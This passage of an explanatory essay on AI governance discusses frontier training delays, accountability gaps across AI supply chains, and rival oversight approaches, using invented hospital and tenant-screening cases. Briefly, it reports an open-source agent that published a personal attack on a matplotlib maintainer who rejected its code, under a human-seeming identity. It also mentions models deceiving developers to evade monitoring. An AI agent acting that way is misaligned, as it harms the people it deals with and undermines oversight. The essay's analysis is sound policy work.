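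Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous models arrive. The number of days is also a poor measure of this delay because its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Preventing a theft would be worth far more than two or three days, but even a long delay would have achieved little if the security was no better in January.

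Neither measure is yet a proper gate. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests show, unless the company chooses to extend it. The pretraining delay comes closer, because Amodei said Anthropic could extend it if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. But he did not publicly define satisfactory progress. Anthropic could write down its criteria before it sees the results, as the FDA requires manufacturers to do.

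### Secrecy, competition and weak evidence

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but usually not when it starts a training run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from an ordinary gap between runs. Anthropic publishes long risk reports, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

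Publishing everything would give thieves details of a company's security and competitors details of its research. Anthropic has instead given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, employee-like access to its models. Larsen and Dean propose that each company also regularly report how it divides its computing power, and that an independent auditor verify the report. This could expose a fake pause, because a large training run uses too much computing power to hide easily from an auditor who can inspect the records. The evaluators also need the right to tell a regulator what they find, or the company will still control what the public learns.

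Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown. A leading company can gain from rules that hold back its competitors. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the rules, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

Competition makes it harder for one company to stop alone. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a careful company that thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it develops powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If stopping hands the lead to the rival, it lowers that chance by 20 percentage points. But this assumes that the rival won't respond. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which a company stops, moves its researchers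 to safety and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. This limits the loss, though the company would have to decide from ambiguous signs whether others were pausing.

A law could apply the same gate to every American developer, but not to foreign ones. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a short compulsory wait seems acceptable, but a delay of several years would require an international agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so his group wants to pause now and negotiate with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it would delay the benefits of AI, such as treatments for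 disease.

Decisions at early gates also rest on weak evidence. Developers can't test a model before it exists, and forecasts from smaller models can miss abilities that appear only in the larger one. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so even a good test result on a finished model is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Developers therefore shouldn't approve a model on test results alone. They also need protections that still work if the tests are wrong, such as access limits like the spending limit on the hotel's account.

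This uncertainty is behind a disagreement about what kind of limit to set. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers to block training or use until a company has the right safeguards, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers a cap on computing power for research, since an inspector can measure computing power without judging whether a model is safe. But a cap would also slow harmless research, and a company could stay under it while leaving its model weights badly protected.

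The evidence problem is a reason for regulators to set different requirements at different gates. Before training, a regulator could require proof that the developer can protect the weights, which doesn't depend on predicting what the model will be able to do. The first compulsory tests of the finished model should come before internal use, when few people have access to it and the previous model can still do most of the work. A delay of a few weeks at that point does much less harm than discovering at release that a faulty model has helped to build its successor.

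## Why responsibility is lost between organisations

When Anthropic delayed its own training run, one company knew the risks, controlled the model and had to answer for the decision. This is less common once other organisations build on a model. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, most proposed rules for algorithms assume that some organisation has the power to control the system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that often no single organisation has that power. They use "accountability" to mean a practical arrangement in which a company has to explain its conduct to a regulator, court or similar body that can impose consequences.

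### Many contributors and no single cause

The many-hands problem is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result that many people helped produce. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers make it worse, because teams write software and often include parts that other companies wrote. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* adds that many suppliers now run their part as an online service, so they keep control of it after the sale.

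The paper mentions a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which collects readings from other people's thermometers. Suppose the thermostat in an empty house turns on the heating when the outside temperature falls to −3°C. The real temperature is −4°C, but the nearest thermometer reads two degrees too warm, so the heating stays off and a pipe bursts. The thermometer's owner never promised accuracy, the weather service tolerates errors of up to three degrees, and the thermostat's maker left no margin for error. Any one of them could have prevented the damage, so each can fairly blame the other two.

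Nissenbaum described three other barriers: treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returns to her work and argues that societies are just as vulnerable today, with more at stake.

Contributors aren't excused because others also contributed. Courts can divide the blame for a road accident between two drivers, and they could do the same for the burst pipe, but first somebody has to find out who contributed.

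### Each company sees only its direct partners

A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, but may know little about organisations one or two steps further away in its supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit on what a company can see the "accountability horizon".

For example, some universities have bought exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the software repeatedly fails to recognise a student, the university receives the complaint but may not know that Amazon's model is involved. Amazon may not know that anyone is using its model in exams, because providers of such services do little to check who their customers are or what they plan to do. Only the software company deals with both, and it may be reluctant to tell the university that the problem is in a product it bought.

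Reed and colleagues suggest that companies keep what they know about risks to themselves mainly because of commercial confidentiality. A supplier may also not realise that it has created a risk, in which case a duty to disclose known risks wouldn't help. Supply chains also change constantly, so a list of suppliers that was complete at launch can be wrong a few months later.

### Engineers and their own modules

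Responsibility can also disappear because of how engineers see their work. They usually divide software into modules, self-contained parts that one person can change without understanding the rest. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who worked on AI at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects across North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers asked participants which ethical issues they felt able and responsible to address.

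The participants generally accepted that AI could cause harm but thought dealing with it was somebody else's job. Those furthest from the final product tended to see their work as neutral. One said "I didn't make the gun", comparing the work to building machines that make pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels.

An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled translation demos from open-source parts. He didn't think looking for bias was his job, because he expected the next engineer to know about it and thought whoever deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Closer to the users, a technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence customers was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

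The first engineer has a point, since nobody can predict every use of a general tool. The translation engineer's position is weaker because he chose the parts and could have tested them. He relied on a later check without knowing whether anyone would do it, and the next engineer could assume that he had already done it.

This is a small study, and 26 of the 27 participants were men. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and they record what engineers said about their work, which may differ from what they did. They still help explain how a check can be missed without anyone deciding to skip it.

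The Montreal summary compares this attitude with that of Nike, which at first denied responsibility for sweatshop conditions in the factories that made its shoes, on the grounds that a subcontractor ran them. The comparison is a little unfair to the engineers, because a company as large as Nike can threaten to take its business elsewhere, while someone who downloads a free translation model has no such influence over its developer.

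### Contracts that pass the risk to the weaker party

Providers of AI services usually offer smaller customers a standard contract. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, warn that model providers can disclaim responsibility through terms that customers can't negotiate, leaving the customer with the legal risk and the damage to its reputation. Changing provider may not help, because there are few alternatives and the customer might have to retrain and retest its system and teach its staff to use it.

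Suppose a company with ten employees sells a booking assistant to dentists and pays a model provider $20,000 a year. The provider updates the model, the assistant starts double-booking patients, and the dentists lose $300,000. If the company's contract with the provider limits the provider's liability to one year's fees, the company has to cover the other $280,000. It may go bankrupt first, in which case the dentists bear most of the loss even though they had no say in that contract.

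Providers can reasonably argue that unlimited liability for uses they can't see would force them to raise prices or turn away risky customers. This argument justifies limiting their liability for uses they couldn't foresee, but it is much weaker when they caused the problem by changing the model, especially without warning.

### Faults that no component has on its own

Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that uses two AI products from different companies. One turns doctors' speech into text and adds it to patients' records, and the other reads the records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but worse at recognising a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis model then misses some patients because the records are wrong.

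Suppose the updated software often mishears "rigors", the medical term for violent shivering. The transcription company's tests show only the overall improvement, and the sepsis company's tests show no change, because its model still works well on accurate records. To find the fault, someone would have to test the two products together using recordings of the affected doctors. A hospital with 20 AI products that each change four times a year would have to consider such a test 80 times a year.

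### Knowledge, power and legal duty

When a system passes from one organisation to another, knowledge of a risk, the power to fix it and the legal duty to deal with it can end up with different organisations. The table applies this to the hospital example, assuming that the sepsis model is an FDA-cleared medical device and the transcription software isn't.

| | What it probably knows | What it can change | Main duties |
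|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription company | It released an update, but it may not know that a sepsis model reads the text | The transcription software | To its customers, under their contracts |
| Records company | Both products use its records | The connection between the two products | To its customers, under their contracts |
| Sepsis model company | Its alerts have become less reliable | Its own model, for example by ignoring dictated notes | To the FDA and its customers |
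| Hospital | Staff missed several cases of sepsis | Whether staff use either product | To its patients |

The sepsis company has the strictest regulatory duties, but it didn't cause the fault and can only work around it. The transcription company could fix the cause in its next update, but it may never hear about the missed cases. New York's hiring law also separates responsibility from the ability to fix the problem, since it makes employers responsible for auditing a model that only the vendor can retrain.

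A contract can move a legal duty to another company as soon as both sides sign it. Knowledge takes longer to pass on, because someone has to write it down and someone else has to understand it. The supplier of a hosted model usually keeps the power to change it. A law that moves only the duty, the knowledge or the power may therefore achieve little. If the transcription company had to warn the hospital about every update, the hospital would know more but still couldn't repair the software. If the law made the transcription company liable for missed sepsis cases, the company would have a reason to look for them but no access to the hospital's records.

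Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is formally responsible but has no authority to act. From 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they draw a more pessimistic conclusion than most studies, arguing that some arrangements of people, companies and systems make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries.

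The main example is an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library, rejected the agent's code change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had accounts on several websites under a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer couldn't easily turn to OpenClaw's developers either, because its licence disclaims liability.

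Nguyen and colleagues' claim that accountability is impossible applies only while the arrangement stays the same. The agent had an operator all along, who could have been found quickly if the website had required operators to identify themselves. The case is a good reason to change such arrangements, but it doesn't prove that nobody can ever be accountable for an agent.

### A supply chain with loops

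An outsider can try to look past the accountability horizon by collecting what companies say in public. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started with 36 major model developers and searched Google for news of their deals in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom. The resulting map contains about 9,700 organisations.

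"Supply chain" suggests a line from chip makers through model developers to users, but Cen and colleagues describe a network with loops. In a loop, the links from each organisation to the next eventually lead back to the first, so nobody is clearly upstream or downstream. For example, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale AI helped Google prepare data for its models, and Google agreed to sell Meta $10 billion of cloud computing. (The reports are from June 2025 and February 2026, so one of these links may have ended before another began.)

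Loops make it harder to match organisations to the stages of a system's life. Suppose the transcription company in the hospital example trains its next model on text from customers' records. The hospital, a deployer at the end of the chain, then also becomes a supplier of training data. Its records contain the misheard words, and no one at the hospital has checked them for use in training because the staff don't think of the hospital as a data supplier. The old model's mistakes can then pass into the new one.

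The bank that found drift in its loan model could collect the new data itself. In the hospital example, one organisation sees the harm and another has to go back a stage.

The list of stages is still useful because any particular version of a model has to go through training before release, so a regulator can require a check between the two. The list is less helpful for deciding which companies should have which duties, since one company can be at several stages at once. Many of the loops that Cen and colleagues describe also involve money. Money doesn't carry faulty data from one model to another, but these loops matter because a company that owns part of its supplier may be slow to complain about it in public.

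The map has large gaps because it relies on public documents in English, found through searches set to San Francisco. It covers the big model developers best and would probably miss a small firm that adapts a model for three local hospitals. The number of organisations falls from about 9,700 to 4,520 when the researchers apply stricter filters, such as excluding those that appear only once or twice. About 80% of the relationships in this smaller set, counted month by month, are each based on a single document. Reports can also disagree. On the same day in February 2026, one article described an Nvidia plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another reported Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion.

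The language model's mistakes seem to be a smaller problem. The researchers took a random sample of 50 relationships and confirmed every detail of 45. Of the other five, one had a single error, and they could no longer check the sources for four.

The map also suggests that a few companies dominate, with the top 10% accounting for about 80% of the links between companies. This is partly a result of the method, because a search that starts with famous developers will find many links to them. More importantly for oversight, news about a deal rarely includes the full contract, so the map can show that one company supplies a model to another, but usually not which of them has to monitor it or pay for any harm.

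### Who finds the incidents

If each company sees only part of a system, outsiders may be the first to notice the harm it causes. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They left out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators found 456 of the incidents (95%), while internal monitoring found only 24. For 77.1% of the incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act describes.

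These figures suggest but can't establish that companies hardly monitor their systems, because the study classified incidents automatically, partly by searching the reports for keywords. A newspaper story about a wrongful arrest may not mention how the software company monitors its product, even if the company has a department for it. The researchers haven't yet compared their method with expert judgement.

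The database also leaves out most incidents that companies discover and fix quietly. Suppose internal monitoring finds 500 incidents and outsiders find another 500. If 5% of the first group and 95% of the second become public, the database will contain 25 incidents found internally and 475 found by outsiders. Outsiders would then appear to find 95% of incidents, although they find only half.

Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on comparing the incidents that companies found themselves with the rest. They found at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 21 of the 24 incidents in the first group (87.5%), but in only 24 of the 456 in the second (5.3%). The comparison is partly circular because they judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light, so an incident found through monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The same problem affects their projection that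 internal monitoring could raise compliance from below 10% to above 85%, although they warn against reading it as cause and effect.

The study also describes the 77.1% as non-compliance, which is misleading. The EU's main rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so these companies weren't breaking Article 72. Many of the incidents may also involve systems that the Act will never cover. The figure could be a rough baseline once the rules apply, if later researchers use the same method.

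Companies' own records show a different pattern. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. But these were operational problems, which software can often detect by itself. An unfair rejection doesn't trigger an alarm, because the system appears to be working normally. The share of harms to people that is found by people rather than monitors is therefore unknown, and probably varies a lot with the type of harm.

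A safer conclusion is that outsiders find most of the failures that become public. Sidhu and colleagues also explain that more internal monitoring might not change this, because the signs of an incident can be spread across several organisations, none of which sees them all. If four hospitals each miss one case of sepsis after the transcription update, each will probably treat it as an isolated mistake. Only someone who had all four reports and knew that the hospitals used the same software would see the pattern.

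### What an injured person can do

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. They argue that each requires a technically and legally possible solution that the organisations involved either agree to or have no choice but to accept. The table applies this to a patient with lasting kidney damage because the hospital in their example missed the signs of sepsis.

| Response | What it would mean here | What could prevent it |
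|---|---|---|
| Recourse: stopping the harm | The hospital turns off the faulty software or returns to the old version | The hospital may blame the sepsis model and leave the transcription software running |
| Repair: putting the harm right | The hospital corrects the record and treats the patient | The kidney damage may be permanent |
| Reparation: compensation | One or more of the organisations pays the patient | The evidence is in the files of four organisations, and the patient may know of only one |
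| Prevention: avoiding a repeat | The companies test future updates together | They may not know about each other, and testing costs money |

The patient has very little power over any of this. The hospital can threaten to cancel its contracts, but the patient probably has no contract with any of the software companies and may not know that the hospital used AI.

Hopkins and colleagues compare what happens in different kinds of market. If one company makes all the software, it can trace and fix the fault without negotiating with anyone. But it also controls the evidence and can blame the way the hospital set up the product. If the hospital buys each product from a different company, it can replace the sepsis model easily, but the replacement will read the same faulty records. An independent records company that connects products from a single AI developer may be better placed to notice a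 harmful update, although it can't repair the models itself.

A claim is much easier to make when everyone knows the cause, as in one ordinary software failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted air travel for millions of people. When Delta sued CrowdStrike for hundreds of millions of dollars, it still had to argue about who should pay, but it knew which company had sent the update and when.

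The hospital case is invented and the markets are simplified, so the analysis identifies obstacles without showing how often they defeat real claims. The patient could avoid some of these obstacles by suing the hospital and leaving it to recover the money from its suppliers. But in many places the patient would have to prove that the hospital was negligent. If the hospital had tested the sepsis model properly and had no warning of the transcription update, the claim could fail, and the patient would have to bring a new claim against companies whose names they may not know.

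## Remedies and rival approaches

Some critics of lifecycle oversight want to repair it by making organisations cooperate when a model passes between them. Others would organise oversight around the tasks of managing risk, attackers' methods, the whole company or the cost of harm. A single invented case makes these proposals easier to compare.

A developer sells a model that predicts from bank records whether a person will pay bills on time. Its training data includes few recent immigrants, and the model treats a short account history as a bad sign. A second company, the adapter, retrains the model to score people who apply to rent homes. A letting agency buys the score and rejects everyone below a cut-off. The agency rejects 30 of every 100 recent immigrants who would pay their rent reliably, compared with 10 of every 100 other applicants who would do so.

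The developer tested the model on bill payments, the adapter tested it on past tenants, and the agency made sure its staff followed the instructions. Nobody compared the groups, because each company assumed that another had done it. Only 5% of reliable applicants are recent immigrants, so the overall error rate among reliable applicants is 11%, which hides the 30% error rate among those immigrants.

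### Joint accountability agreements

In a joint accountability agreement, organisations that work on the same AI system divide up the ethical responsibilities in writing. The idea dates from 2024, and its proponents had in mind one team that builds a model, another that tests it and a third that keeps it secure. These could be separate companies or departments of the same company. The proponents argued that ordinary contracts almost never deal with ethical risks. The table lists the agreement's seven parts, with terms that the companies in the tenant case might choose.

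| Part of the agreement | Possible terms for the tenant score |
|---|---|
| Roles, responsibilities and resources | The adapter compares error rates between groups, and the developer pays half the cost |
| Legal and regulatory compliance | The agency finds out which discrimination laws apply to renting |
| Framework for managing risk | All three companies rate risks on the same scale |
| Safety and ethical standards, and performance measures | No group's error rate may be more than three percentage points above the overall rate |
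| Liability and accountability | The adapter answers complaints, and can recover its costs from the developer if the training data was at fault |
| Monitoring and auditing | The agency reports its rejections every three months, and an auditor checks them once a year |
| Termination and transition | If the developer withdraws the model, it supports the old version for six months |

Under these terms, the adapter would have found an error rate of 30%, above the 14% limit, and the agency would never have used the score. The agreement works here because it assigns one company a check that all three had left to someone else.

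The proponents admit that such agreements need a lot of trust and openness, which competitors may not have. The adapter, for example, might refuse to share its test results in case the developer starts selling its own tenant score. A small letting agency also can't make a large developer sign. Penalties for a breach could range from corrective work to a lawsuit, but the companies choose them, and the rejected applicants have no say. The proponents report no trial showing whether companies would sign such a contract or keep to it.

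### Information duties at each handover

Requiring companies to share what they know would be less demanding. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of an American government report, recommends that developers tell deployers about a system's intended uses, and that deployers tell developers how they changed it and what effects it had. In the tenant case, the adapter would learn that few of the training records came from recent immigrants, and the developer would learn that the agency was rejecting many such applicants.

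Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, wants regulators to make such exchanges compulsory, partly because a small company that deals with the public may lack the access or skill to fix a problem itself. He compares dataset documentation with records of where gold was mined. Gold mined illegally on indigenous land in Brazil may have ended up in phones and games consoles despite the electronics industry's codes of conduct and supplier audits. AI documentation could fail in the same way if nobody checks it against the actual data.

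Too much information is also a problem. Brown cites research on one widely used AI framework that depended on more than 130 other software libraries. If each came with a ten-page description, the adapter would have more than 1,300 pages to read and could easily miss the line about immigrants. A short list of known weaknesses would avoid this, but it only deals with ignorance. The adapter could still read the warning, decide that a proper test costs too much and sell the score anyway.

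### Shared incident reports and a single coordinator

Suppose 40 letting agencies use the score and each receives one complaint from a recent immigrant. Nobody would see the pattern without all the reports, as with the four hospitals that each missed one case of sepsis. Shared incident reporting is meant to bring such reports together.

One obstacle is that existing schemes differ on what to report. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD and the EU define incidents by harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. California's definition, which New York has adopted, includes some cases where a frontier model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but it wouldn't include a biased tenant-screening score.

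The schemes also have no agreed way to count incidents. The tenant score could be recorded as one faulty model, 40 agencies or several thousand rejected applicants, and comparing databases that count differently would be meaningless. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common reporting template. They also point out that mature high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses, while no such system is widely used for AI.

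A common template would make the 40 complaints easier to connect, but rejected applicants rarely know they have grounds to complain. For this kind of harm, regular figures on who gets rejected would probably reveal more than incident reports.

Somebody also needs the authority to act on the reports. Proponents of joint agreements acknowledge that a single body overseeing everyone could ensure that every responsibility was assigned, but no such body exists. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the American executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect that the industry will capture the organisation or that its rules will be stifling. Lawfare argues that carefully designing the organisation's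 governance and its relationship with the agency could limit both dangers.

Even a well-designed body of this kind would have no power over the adapter or the letting agency, and would cover the developer only if the developer built frontier models. A single coordinator for all AI systems would need to understand housing, medicine, banking and many other fields. It seems more practical to let an existing housing regulator take the lead and give it the right to demand records from all three companies.

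### NIST's four functions

The functional approach organises oversight by task instead of by stage. The leading example is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size. It groups the work into four functions:

- Govern means setting policies, assigning responsibilities and getting staff to take risks seriously.
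- Map means working out where people will use the system, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure means testing for those risks and tracking them.
- Manage means deciding which risks matter most and acting on them.

In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the Govern function applies all the time, while an organisation can apply the other three functions (Map, Measure and Manage) to a particular system at a particular stage. The actions under each function aren't a checklist and don't necessarily have to be taken in order.

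Supporters like this approach because some important work doesn't belong to any single stage. For example, a company has to decide who can overrule a launch and guard against dishonest employees throughout. Ee and colleagues add that such measures remain useful when the technology changes and give some protection against risks nobody predicted. NIST also spent 18 months on its framework, with comments from government, industry and civil society, so companies have something detailed to start from. But it is less detailed than its equivalent in cybersecurity, where NIST has a catalogue of more than 1,000 specific safeguards. AI had no such catalogue when Ee and colleagues wrote in 2023.

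If one company had made and used the tenant score, the four functions could have worked well. The company would have identified recent immigrants as a group at risk when mapping, and found the 30% when measuring. With three companies, the developer maps the risks of predicting bill payments and the adapter maps the risks of screening tenants. The bias comes from screening tenants with data collected to predict bill payments, so each company can map its own part carefully and still miss it.

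Proponents of joint agreements argue that the functions in NIST's framework don't match the way companies divide their work, so a function, like a stage, can end up with no company responsible for it. Their own suggested division doesn't entirely solve this problem, because it gives both the builders and the testers a share of measuring. The agreement would still have to name who runs each test. Govern may be the hardest function to divide, because no manager has authority over all three companies.

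The framework is also under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 version lists fairness, including the management of harmful biases, among the features of trustworthy AI. It is unclear how much guidance on bias the next version will contain.

### Starting from the attacker

The threat-based approach starts with a list of what attackers might do. A company then checks whether its defences would prevent or detect each action, often by staging the attack. In cybersecurity the standard list is ATT&CK, from the American research organisation MITRE. In 2023 it had more than 300 techniques, grouped under 14 aims such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. A companion list called ATLAS covers attacks on machine learning.

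Supporters argue that defences that seem sensible to their builders can fail against an opponent searching for gaps. Ee and colleagues would extend the lists to attacks that use AI against other people, such as large-scale phishing. They also warn against publishing everything, since a complete list of ways to misuse a model would help attackers too.

A company needs more than a list to know what to do about each item on it. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 medium-sized and large companies in which 81% used ATT&CK, but only 57% of respondents found it helpful for identifying gaps in their security tools. Many had trouble connecting the techniques it lists to their own products.

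The bigger limitation is that plenty of harm involves no attacker. Nobody tampered with the tenant score, so a search for hostile acts would have missed its bias. The search might have revealed that applicants could raise their scores by moving the same money between two accounts, a separate problem that the agency would want to know about.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI rules apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. They give the example of a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general AI models.

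Some critics argue that rules based on a model's features go out of date too quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That year, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better than many frontier models at maths and coding because it could reason for longer before answering. It was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover. Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data.

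Some risks don't come from any single model. A rival government might steal a valuable training method from a company, or the company might hire a saboteur. A company might also own one model that can carry out long tasks but lacks knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. The two together could be much more dangerous than either alone, and testing each model at its own checkpoints could miss this.

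Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something its maker does after producing it, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A bank's products can quickly become risky if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A hosted AI model is more like a bank's products, since its developer keeps changing it. Company-level rules also avoid some arguments about when an updated model counts as new, because the developer would report regularly on everything it trains, stores or deploys.

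A developer could try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, and the problem is more pressing now that open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

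Entity-based rules could also vary in strictness, from requiring developers to publish test results to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. California's SB 53 already reserves its main duties for developers with large revenues. But ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

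The proposal wouldn't help with the tenant score, because Ball and Ramakrishnan leave out systems that do only one job. A rule about particular uses of AI would be more relevant. They criticise a Texas bill of this kind, under which even an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment. But they accept that such assessments could be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and screening tenants is much closer to lending than to advertising a job.

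### Making companies pay for harm

Under a liability approach, the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause and lets them choose their own precautions. Supporters think a developer knows better than a legislator whether to collect more data, restrict sales or hire more testers. Companies whose products hurt nobody also avoid a lot of paperwork. In the United States, companies already have a general duty to take reasonable care. California's SB 1047 would have spelled out this duty for frontier developers and let the state's attorney general seek damages if a breach caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan have taken different positions on whether new AI rules should replace this kind of liability or use it.

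One clear advantage of liability in the tenant case is that it could reach all three companies, whatever their size. Whether it would change their behaviour depends on how many victims win claims. Suppose the score costs 60 recent immigrants €5,000 each in a year, or €300,000 in total, and the developer could fix its training data for €50,000. If the developer expects to pay for all the harm, it will fix the data. If only one victim in ten wins a claim, the total bill is €30,000, and the developer saves money by doing nothing. If a court then splits that bill equally between the three companies, the developer pays only €10,000.

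Most victims, like the patient in the sepsis example, would struggle to trace the cause, and companies can make this harder. Brown describes an American gunshot-detection company that withheld its internal records in court cases, so defence lawyers couldn't examine how its system worked. In 2022 the EU proposed a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, but it never became law.

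Liability works best when victims can easily recognise the harm and prove its cause. It also depends on records of what each company knew and tested, which companies might not keep unless another rule required them to.

### How strong is the case against organising by stage?

Ee and colleagues make the most direct comparison between the lifecycle approach and two of its rivals. They warn that a company that plans its work stage by stage can overlook tasks that span all the stages, such as governance, disclosure and security against insiders. It may also focus on its own activities and ignore what others do, such as the outside developers who quickly began building autonomous agents on GPT-4 after OpenAI released it. They add that the industry had no agreed, detailed list of what to do at each stage of frontier development.

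The comparison rests mainly on an analogy with cybersecurity and one worked example. The example uses the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Ee and colleagues matched the seven main commitments to lifecycle stages and to NIST's functions. They left the threat-based approach out of the example because too little material existed for it.

| Commitment | Lifecycle stage | NIST function |
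|---|---|---|
| Test security before release | Testing | Govern, Map, Measure |
| Share information about safety | Several | Govern |
| Protect models from hackers and insiders | Several | None |
| Let outsiders report vulnerabilities | Operation and monitoring | Measure |
| Make AI-generated content identifiable | Testing | Govern, Measure, Manage |
| Publish key facts about models | Deployment | Govern, Map |
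| Study risks to society | Planning | Govern, Map |

Two of the seven commitments didn't fit within a single stage, which supports the criticism. But the commitment on hackers and insiders didn't fit NIST's AI framework at all, so Ee and colleagues had to refer readers to NIST's separate framework for cybersecurity. This is awkward because insider security is one of their main examples of work that the functional approach handles well.

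The two approaches also revealed different gaps. Sorting by stage showed that the companies had promised little about early development, while sorting by function showed that they hadn't promised to base release decisions on test results. This is a decent argument for using both, but the exercise couldn't show that companies that use either approach have fewer failures. Ee and colleagues recommend starting with NIST's functions, mostly because they were the most developed in 2023, and call all three approaches complementary.

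Defenders of the lifecycle approach can accept most of this criticism. Plans that a developer writes for itself neglect other organisations, but a lifecycle can include several, as the EU AI Act does by setting duties for providers, importers and deployers. Governance and security can run alongside the stages.

They can also reply that the rival approaches all need checks at particular moments. Guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, on applying NIST's framework to general-purpose AI tells developers to update their risk assessments when deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company might have to disclose major decisions, including releasing a new model, between its regular reports. A company worried about poisoned data has to inspect it before training. Even a court deciding whether the adapter took reasonable care would want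 to know what the adapter tested before selling the score. Officials may also step in at release without a formal rule. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases using unspecified criteria.

This reply argues convincingly for checks at particular stages, but it doesn't show that stages should be the main way to organise oversight. Combining approaches also costs money. A small organisation adapting an AI system could spend its whole safety budget matching one framework to another and still not compare the two groups of tenants.

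For the tenant score, the law should probably require the adapter to make that comparison before the first sale, since the adapter chose the new use and has the records of past tenants. The developer would have to disclose the gap in its data, and the agency would have to report whom it rejects. The test would be cheap. Records of 2,000 reliable tenants would include about 100 recent immigrants, and if the score wrongly rejected 30 of them, the true rate of wrongful rejection for that group would plausibly be between 22% and 40%. That range is wide, but it is far enough above 11% to stop the sale.
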